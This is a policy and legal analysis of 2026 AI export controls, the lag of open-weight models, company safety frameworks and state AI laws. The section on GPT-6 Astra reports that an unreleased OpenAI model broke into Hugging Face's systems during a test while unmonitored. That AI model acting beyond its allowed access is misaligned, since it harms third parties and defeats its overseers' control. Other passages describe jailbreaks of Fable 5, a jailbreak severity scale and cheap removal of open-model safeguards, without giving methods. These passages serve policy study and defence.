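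Chinese export law had already played some part in a large AI deal. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the authorities investigated Manus and several other start-ups for possible export-control violations. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, according to Mint. The reports don't cite the catalogue as the legal basis for that order, and the planning agency doesn't run it, so export controls were part of the scrutiny but not necessarily the reason for the order. The registration rule would apply directly to a similar sale if the start-up owned one of the 40 technologies.

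### Macron's objection

The June order took effect days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian in France, where President Emmanuel Macron objected to it. According to The National Law Review, he warned over lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said it would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that build on their products.

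Macron objected to treating allies as adversaries but did not oppose controls as such. In *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), he calls for better regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes his argument that Europe needed Mythos to protect its energy, water and health networks. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that the leaders and executives discussed giving access through "trusted partners".

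The Commerce Department adopted that phrase nine days later, but its list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 contained American organisations. The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and there is no public evidence that Macron's plea was the reason. The G7 planned a September meeting of ministers to discuss common standards for frontier models, but it is unclear whether it produced any promise of access.

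The other response was to reduce Europe's dependence. Macron also promised new French efforts, which WOKV, an American radio station, described as an "insurance policy". Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called for greater European digital autonomy in its note *Dependence Day?* (2026). The European Union avoided a public quarrel and asked for closer cooperation with Washington.

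Autonomy in AI will be hard to achieve for countries other than the United States and China. The National Law Review reports that about 90% of the computing power for developing frontier models is under American or Chinese control. It considers France's Mistral the only company elsewhere that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. Many national AI projects build on American or Chinese models.

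### One company and three legal systems

Suppose a machine-tool maker in Lyon wants an AI assistant for its engineers. It has offices in Britain and India, and some of its drawings contain technology on the EU's control list. It can subscribe to Claude Fable 5, which runs on American servers, or download GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, and run it in its own building.

Fable 5 is more capable, but the company would have lost it on 12 June without notice. A second order might affect the company more than its American competitors. A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship, so next time it might be able to cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. Uploading the drawings to Virginia would also export listed technology from France. A general EU authorisation covers many exports to the United States,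 but the company has to check that it covers this one.

No government can switch off the copy of GLM-5.2 in Lyon. The drawings also stay in the building, so they are not exported to Virginia. But the model's developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is on the US Entity List. The listing restricts what others may send to Z.ai, so downloading the model is not the problem. If an engineer asks Z.ai for help with a bug and attaches a file containing American technology, the engineer's company may need a US licence to send it.

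Z.ai could stop publishing its best models and instead offer the company a private, customised version to install in Lyon. China's proposed catalogue would treat that delivery as an export if the model met one of the tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, also says that newer licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

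European law then applies to what the company does with the model. If it trains its copy on the drawings and sends the new weights to India, an authority could argue that the file contains listed technology. The British office would need to check UK law before passing the file on. If the drawings include controlled American technology, a Chinese engineer's access to them in Lyon may also count as a reexport to China under US law, although it isn't an export under EU law. French employment law restricts discrimination by nationality, so the company can't simply exclude him.

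The company should probably use Fable 5 for work that really benefits from it, and keep the downloaded model tested and ready as a fallback. It would still have to classify its drawings, because the rules in all of these regimes depend on what information is transferred as well as which model processed it.

### Why released weights escape control

Published model weights are not subject to the EAR, and EU and British law have similar exclusions for information in the public domain. A government can act before a developer publishes weights, but it can do little afterwards because anyone may already have a copy, and the copies work without the developer's servers.

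Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards that companies rely on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers of closed models can monitor use, ban customers, improve their filters and withdraw a model. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up these options. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

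Open weights also have benefits, as AISI points out. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone else, and the developer can't change the copy the hospital is using.

The developer therefore makes the most important decision before release. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is a short time to prepare for an irreversible release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) treats the delay as a sign of how close Chinese models had come.

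Governments can still restrict the chips that run open models, or forbid their own agencies and contractors to use the models. These measures reduce use slightly, but they would not stop a criminal group that already has a model's file and enough hardware.

### How far behind the open models are

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, measures the gap by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, much as an examining board compares students who sat different papers. On the scale it uses, the chance that a model solves a task is:

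probability = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore multiplies the odds of success by 10. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI converts scores into a time gap by finding when the best American models had reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. The estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's model and the American models score almost equally on competition mathematics, where both are near the maximum. On an unpublished software test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored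 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of about six months. In cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also found a four-month gap on 70 short cyber tasks, and a gap of almost seven months on longer simulated attacks, in which a model must move through a whole network. AISI considers the results on longer attacks weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests.

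| Model | Tester | What it measured | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several subjects combined | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Under 7 months |

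The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate how many months Kimi K3 is behind the best models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But it never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they chose, while the best models did so for about half of 41 known flaws.

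Later estimates disagree. The House Homeland Security Committee says the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Both can be right, because Barry combines many cyber tests, while the committee relies on one ability, building complete exploits, which is among the most dangerous.

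In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the answers of American models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark. This difference can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on that benchmark rise.

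Official measurements may become rarer. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI's model assessments had reportedly been blocked.

### What a delay is worth

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Trump's order of 2 June sought to give trusted partners the same kind of head start.

The United States has a serious reason to restrict foreign access to its models. Some foreign customers will try to get around a model's safeguards, and some will train their own models on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to obtain answers for training. If those answers account for much of China's progress, open access to American models gives defenders less time. A government can also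 restore access after a few months, but it cannot undo a competitor's release of model weights.

The argument against export controls on closed models is that they can leave foreign defenders too little time to prepare before an open model catches up. Suppose a closed model appears in January, an open model matches it in July, and a hospital in Lyon needs four months with the closed model to find and fix its weaknesses. If the hospital gets access in January, it finishes in May, two months before attackers can download an equivalent. If export controls delay its access until April, it finishes in August, a month too late. American defenders could share fixes for common software, but they would not find mistakes in the hospital's own network.

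The delay also does not protect against models that are already public. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in late September and early October, an attacker breached several South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool built on a DeepSeek model. The attack supports the committee's concern about open models, but withholding American models from South Korean defenders would not have made it harder. A ban may also push foreign companies towards the Chinese models that worry US officials.

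In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Similarly, officials who treat every extra month as valuable will always have a reason to keep foreigners out. On the present figures, a short restriction while a company repairs a serious flaw does little harm to foreign defenders, and the 18-day restriction in June was short by this standard. A lasting ban on all foreigners would waste much of the time defenders outside the United States have to prepare. Giving vetted foreign hospitals, banks and utilities early access would preserve more of that time, although each additional partner increases the risk that access will leak. Once an equally capable open model is available, restricting the closed one does little to stop attackers and still handicaps the defenders who cannot use it.

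## What company capability tiers measure and what they require

Before a government considers restricting a model, its developer has normally tested the model against the thresholds in the company's own safety framework.

### The thresholds

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The table leaves out Google's levels for manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

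| Company and level | What the model can do | What the company then requires or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Filters, vetting of users who are exempt from them, searches for jailbreaks, protection of the weights |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | At least the same protections, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers |
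| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | A published account of the model's abilities, the monitoring and the remaining risk |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, research on stronger security, outside review |
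| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Meaningfully help novices to create known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use |
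| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security |
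| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Help actors with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Protection of the weights, and a reasoned case for safety before general release |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | As for weapons of mass destruction |

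Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. Anthropic instead restricts cyber uses through filters and selective access, which it can set without deciding that a model has reached a tier.

These thresholds mostly measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model does not drop to a lower tier when a competitor publishes an equally capable one. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, exempted closed weights once a published model matched them.

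Both companies take competitors into account later, when they decide what to do about the risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor.

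Under its threshold for AI research, Anthropic counts progress as having doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. In its example, a normal year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of 9. A year of doubled progress would therefore multiply the total by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough, because twice the effort need not produce twice the progress.

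### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, equipped with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It runs automated tests first, and chooses in advance a score on each that will serve as a warning sign. If the scores are high or hard to interpret, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

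The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

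At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, receive the report afterwards. They must approve it beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway. Google also leaves the decision to its own governance bodies.

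In all three companies, people responsible for the company's commercial success also decide whether a model is safe enough. They know far more about the model than BIS does, but they have an interest in the answer. Outside reviewers can criticise the decision, and Anthropic requires a full external review in some cases, but none of the frameworks lets an outsider veto it.

Companies can also change the thresholds. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the novel-weapons threshold at significant help towards weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. On 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company revised this threshold. It is now easier to reach in one way, because the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19's, but harder in another, because the model has to replace rare experts instead of helping significantly.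 It is hard to say which change matters more. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind, and it published (2026) both versions side by side.

The policy has also become less specific about safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the original version listed the protections each level needed and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of the research institute RAND's five levels, but does not promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

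### Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In Anthropic's judgement, it could seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not stand in for a leading weapons scientist.

The model therefore has the protections for CB-1. Filters check conversations for help with such weapons, and a vetted laboratory can get an exemption for legitimate work. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks by running its own tests, rewarding outsiders who report them, and using intelligence about attackers. It also protects the model's weights from theft.

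If a later model reached CB-2, Anthropic would extend these protections to more kinds of requests and recommend ways for governments to detect the threat. Anthropic would not automatically have to stop selling the model. Its firmest commitments to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

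### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that recent tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with filters against advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the full cyber abilities.

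The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document after Astra's tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

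These measures were expensive, so the tier evidently affected what OpenAI did. But outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because the 2025 framework, apparently still the latest edition, has no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

A tier also helps only if the company recognises the danger in time. In July, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

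### Why a tier is not an export classification

No entry on the Commerce Control List refers to a company's capability tiers. When Anthropic places a model at CB-1, the weights therefore don't receive a control list number, and no duty to apply for a licence arises. If the weights of Claude Opus 5.5 are an EAR99 item, they would also have been one if Anthropic had placed the model below CB-1.

A low tier does not protect a company from an export order either. BIS can send an "is informed" letter based on its own view of who might get an item and what they might do with it. The June 2026 order concerned an ability for which Anthropic had no threshold. OpenAI, however, released a model at its highest cyber tier without any publicly known export order.

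A tier can still matter as evidence. If a developer has announced that its model can break into well-defended systems by itself, it would find it hard to claim later that it saw no danger in a suspicious customer. Officials could also cite the announcement to explain why they consider a risk unacceptable. But the risk would still have to be one the law covers, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, and officials would need the power to restrict the export or service involved.

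Export law hardly appears in the frameworks. Anthropic mentions it once, as a possible reason for removing information from a published Risk Report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, not for export licences. OpenAI does not mention export law, though it refers to legal controls on nuclear information and says it would consult the US government about nuclear risks. Google's September 2025 framework does not appear to discuss export licences either. The companies' legal departments presumably handle licences, so the absence doesn't mean that the companies ignore them.

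### Purpose, ownership and nationality

Companies often decide who can use their strongest cyber models by looking at the user's purpose, because professional testers and criminals can make the same requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and harmless work such as installing security updates. Testers do high-risk work every day with their clients' permission, but Fable 5's filters cannot verify that permission, so they block such work for everybody until Anthropic has better ways to recognise legitimate users.

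Project Glasswing deals with this by giving selected organisations access to a model with fewer filters. OpenAI's Daybreak programme likewise aims to give defenders less restrictive cyber safeguards. Anthropic had planned tiered access since 2024, when it said it would judge partners by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use was.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has also screened companies by ownership. It does not sell to organisations controlled from places where it offers no service, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres similarly takes into account where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

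The deemed-export rule ignores both the user's purpose and the employer's owners, and looks only at the person's nationality and immigration status.

The table applies these approaches to four hypothetical people in the United States. The last column is based on a requirement that, like the June order's, covers all foreign persons.

| User | Trusted-access programme | Anthropic's ownership rule | Licence requirement for foreign persons |
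|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa who defends a vetted American bank's network | Probably allowed | Allowed | Needs a licence |
| An American at an Illinois company that a Shanghai firm owns | Probably refused | Refused | No licence |
| An American hobbyist who tests security at home | Probably refused | Allowed | No licence |
| An Indian programmer with a green card at a vetted power company | Probably allowed | Allowed | No licence |

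The results differ because each approach addresses a different danger. Vetting by purpose is the best protection against a criminal who is American. The ownership rule makes it harder for a rival laboratory to buy access through a subsidiary and train its own model on the answers. Nationality is a weak guide to either danger, although it may indicate which government can put pressure on a person. Admitting only Americans therefore doesn't keep out every criminal, and a company that vets carefully by purpose can still break a nationality rule.

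### What a licence would demand

If the Commerce Department licensed foreign use of a hosted model instead of banning it, the licence would probably come with conditions. A licence that named approved organisations and covered their foreign staff, as the exemption of 26 June did, would let the developer avoid most nationality checks. If the licence distinguished between individuals, the developer would have to determine who was a foreign person, control indirect access, and keep records.

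Existing identity checks would help only partly with nationality. OpenAI lists identity verification as a possible safeguard for tracing users and stopping banned ones from opening new accounts. A passport check would usually reveal citizenship, but a driving licence would not. A foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a "foreign person" under the EAR, because the term excludes permanent residents and refugees. A payment address or internet connection suggests a user's location, not their nationality.

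The developer learns even less about individual employees from ownership checks. Anthropic may know that a bank in New York has American owners without knowing the citizenship of any analyst there.

Indirect access is probably the hardest part. Greenberg Traurig warns that controls might have to cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to a restricted model. Suppose a software firm in Ohio builds a help-desk agent on such a model, and a Brazilian contractor in Denver asks it a question. The developer sees a request from an American firm and has no sign that a foreigner wrote it. Another agent might send requests overnight on behalf of staff in several countries.

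A developer could require customers by contract to exclude foreign persons and could audit some customers, but the developer would still depend on customers' honesty and competence. Customers would also need to know which model they were using. Greenberg Traurig advises them to check model aliases, fallback settings and cloud providers that route their requests, since software may switch to the newest model automatically.

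The EAR generally require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. AI companies already keep extensive logs, but mostly to catch misuse. Anthropic's 30-day storage of conversations would not meet a five-year requirement, though the requirement might cover only records of who had access and on what basis. Customers would need records too. Greenberg Traurig recommends that they keep proof of when they cut off a suspended model and what they used instead.

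Vetting organisations for trusted access is the current practice that comes closest to meeting a licence condition. Ordinary subscriptions and models built into other companies' products are much further from meeting one.

### The legal risks of checking nationality

A company may break export law if it doesn't check its staff's citizenship or immigration status carefully enough, but excessive checks may break other laws. 8 U.S.C. § 1324b restricts discrimination by citizenship status or national origin in hiring and firing. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports. An AI company would need to limit its checks to staff who will handle controlled technology and ask them only for proof of the relevant status.

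California's Unruh Civil Rights Act also protects customers against discrimination by citizenship or immigration status, but exempts checks that federal law requires. A developer following a valid federal order should therefore have a good defence, but a developer that excludes foreigners in case an order arrives has a weaker one.

European privacy law also complicates citizenship checks. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to collect personal data such as a passport number. A legal obligation qualifies only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a US government order is not enough by itself. The company could try to rely on its legitimate interest in obeying American law, but it would have to weigh that interest against users' privacy. It could reduce the risk by having a specialist firm check the document and storing only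 the result. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow collection of citizenship data, but telling users about a check does not by itself make the check lawful.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way to measure this. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

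The score adds up points for four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score requires output at an expert's level, or a great saving of time for experts.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target and task the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
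- Discoverability is how easily attackers can get the technique. A public one gets full points, and one that takes specialists months to find gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria. Otherwise the total gives a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the technique has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon.

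Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very common piece of software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find it early that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behavior adds no capability and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt removing a model's restrictions across many kinds of attack would be rated CJS-4, at the other end of the scale.

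If Amazon's technique only let Fable 5 find flaws that many weaker models could also find, as Anthropic says, it would rate CJS-0 on the scale. If it gave the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials said, it would score very high on capability gain and probably on breadth. The scale cannot settle the dispute until someone tests the technique on harder targets.

The emphasis on capability gain also favours Anthropic's position, but it is sensible because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that produces only what a free tool offers. Independent assessors would improve the draft more than a different formula would. The draft also does not link any level to a government response, so a developer could report a CJS-2 jailbreak and still not know whether to expect an export order.

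### Laws that bind companies to their frameworks

Company frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI, laws in California, New York and the European Union then built on them. These laws make parts of a framework enforceable, mostly by requiring a company to write one, publish or submit it, and follow it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they reduce the risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

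California's SB 53 requires a developer to keep the commitments in its safety framework but doesn't set how strict they must be. Suppose a developer's framework says it filters answers about biological weapons for every model above a certain threshold. If the developer turned off the filter to save money, the attorney general could sue. But the developer could instead raise the threshold, publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and then turn off the filter for models below the new threshold. The reasons would have to be honest, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

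A company's best-known safety policy may not be the one that is legally enforceable. Anthropic says it deals with California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents and does not use the law's definition of catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it says applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework might therefore not violate the duty to follow the California framework, though a false public statement about that promise could still cause legal trouble.

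California's SB 53 covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is designed for harm to thousands of people or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A company could therefore follow the framework fully and still have to do more to comply with SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

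The EU AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to define risk tiers in advance, describe the safeguards for each and give their framework to the European Commission's AI Office.

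A company may leave the Code, but it must then show that it meets the Act in another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore object that a company's safeguards are inadequate, whereas California's attorney general mainly asks whether the company has kept its commitments.

None of these laws requires a licence before release or makes access depend on a user's nationality. They also do not protect a developer from an export order, so a company could follow its framework, comply with California and EU law, and still receive one from BIS.

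## Should safety policies be judged by state controls?

A company can obey every law about its safety policy and still receive an export order. Whether the order counts against the policy depends on what one expects of it. The mildest expectation is that the policy should show how the company complies with export law. A stronger one is that its thresholds should match the government's. The strongest is that a government decision about a model should determine whether the policy was adequate.

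### Showing how a policy meets export law

BIS comes closest to asking for this, but it asks chip suppliers, not AI developers. According to the National Law Review, under the November 2026 rule BIS expects a supplier who claims they didn't know about a forbidden use to have records of the data centre's checks on its customers. No major developer or official appears to have proposed a similar requirement for AI safety policies.

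It would be sensible to ask companies to explain their export compliance in their safety policies. Safety staff and export lawyers need many of the same facts, such as who holds the weights, which employees can inspect them and which customers use a version with fewer filters. If they plan separately, a company may promise outside testing that it then needs a licence to carry out. Explaining its export compliance would also require a company to check in advance whether it could tell foreign users from American ones. Anthropic could not, so an order about foreigners shut out all users.

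Nobody knows exactly what the law requires. Reddie argues that neither companies nor the government clearly understand where responsibility for access to a hosted model begins and ends. A developer that published its own interpretation might weaken its legal position. If it wrote that it treats hosted use as an export, it would concede the point Commerce has most trouble proving. If it wrote that it does not, Commerce could later cite the passage as evidence that the company knew of the risk and went ahead.

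A company could avoid most of this problem by publishing only what is fairly settled, such as how it controls the weights, foreign employees' access to them, and sales to embargoed countries. The requirement would then be useful but limited, because a developer could keep perfect export records even if its model's filters hardly worked.

### Matching the state's thresholds

Both Anthropic and OpenAI want common standards, but neither proposes basing them on export law. When Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress adopt the common core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a single national framework.

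The main argument for a common threshold is that it stops companies from competing by loosening their own. If each developer sets its own threshold, the one with the loosest can release first and spend less on safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework already allows the company to relax its protections in some circumstances if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without such protections. OpenAI expects the competitive pressure to grow as AI speeds up AI research.

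Companies could also compete by choosing lenient evaluators. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns that developers may look for "whichever evaluator(s) will ask the least of them". It suggests that the government rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high.

A state's thresholds may measure the wrong thing. The Harvard Law Review notes that the June order restricted people by citizenship as well as by location. It would not have restricted an American criminal in Ohio, and a company that copied its threshold would do nothing about domestic misuse. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls but could regulate AI better at home.

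The threshold may also be impossible to meet. Anthropic said on the day of the order that recalling every company's models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Reddie, who had no such interest, also thinks that a regime that assumes perfect technical control may leave no room for useful frontier models.

Legislators could answer these objections by setting thresholds for dangerous abilities that apply to all users, regardless of nationality. The classified cyber threshold in Trump's order of 2 June is a step towards this. Companies could match such a threshold if officials published enough of it.

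Matching a state's threshold should be the minimum for a company's safety policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state AI bills and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. When a state copies what companies already do, a company that matches the state's threshold is only following common industry practice.

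### Treating a state decision as the test of adequacy

Some officials came close to this position in June. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" when it did not withdraw Fable 5. Sacks in effect treated Anthropic's disagreement with the government about risk as a failure of safety judgement.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give officials' judgement legal force. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. Developers could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

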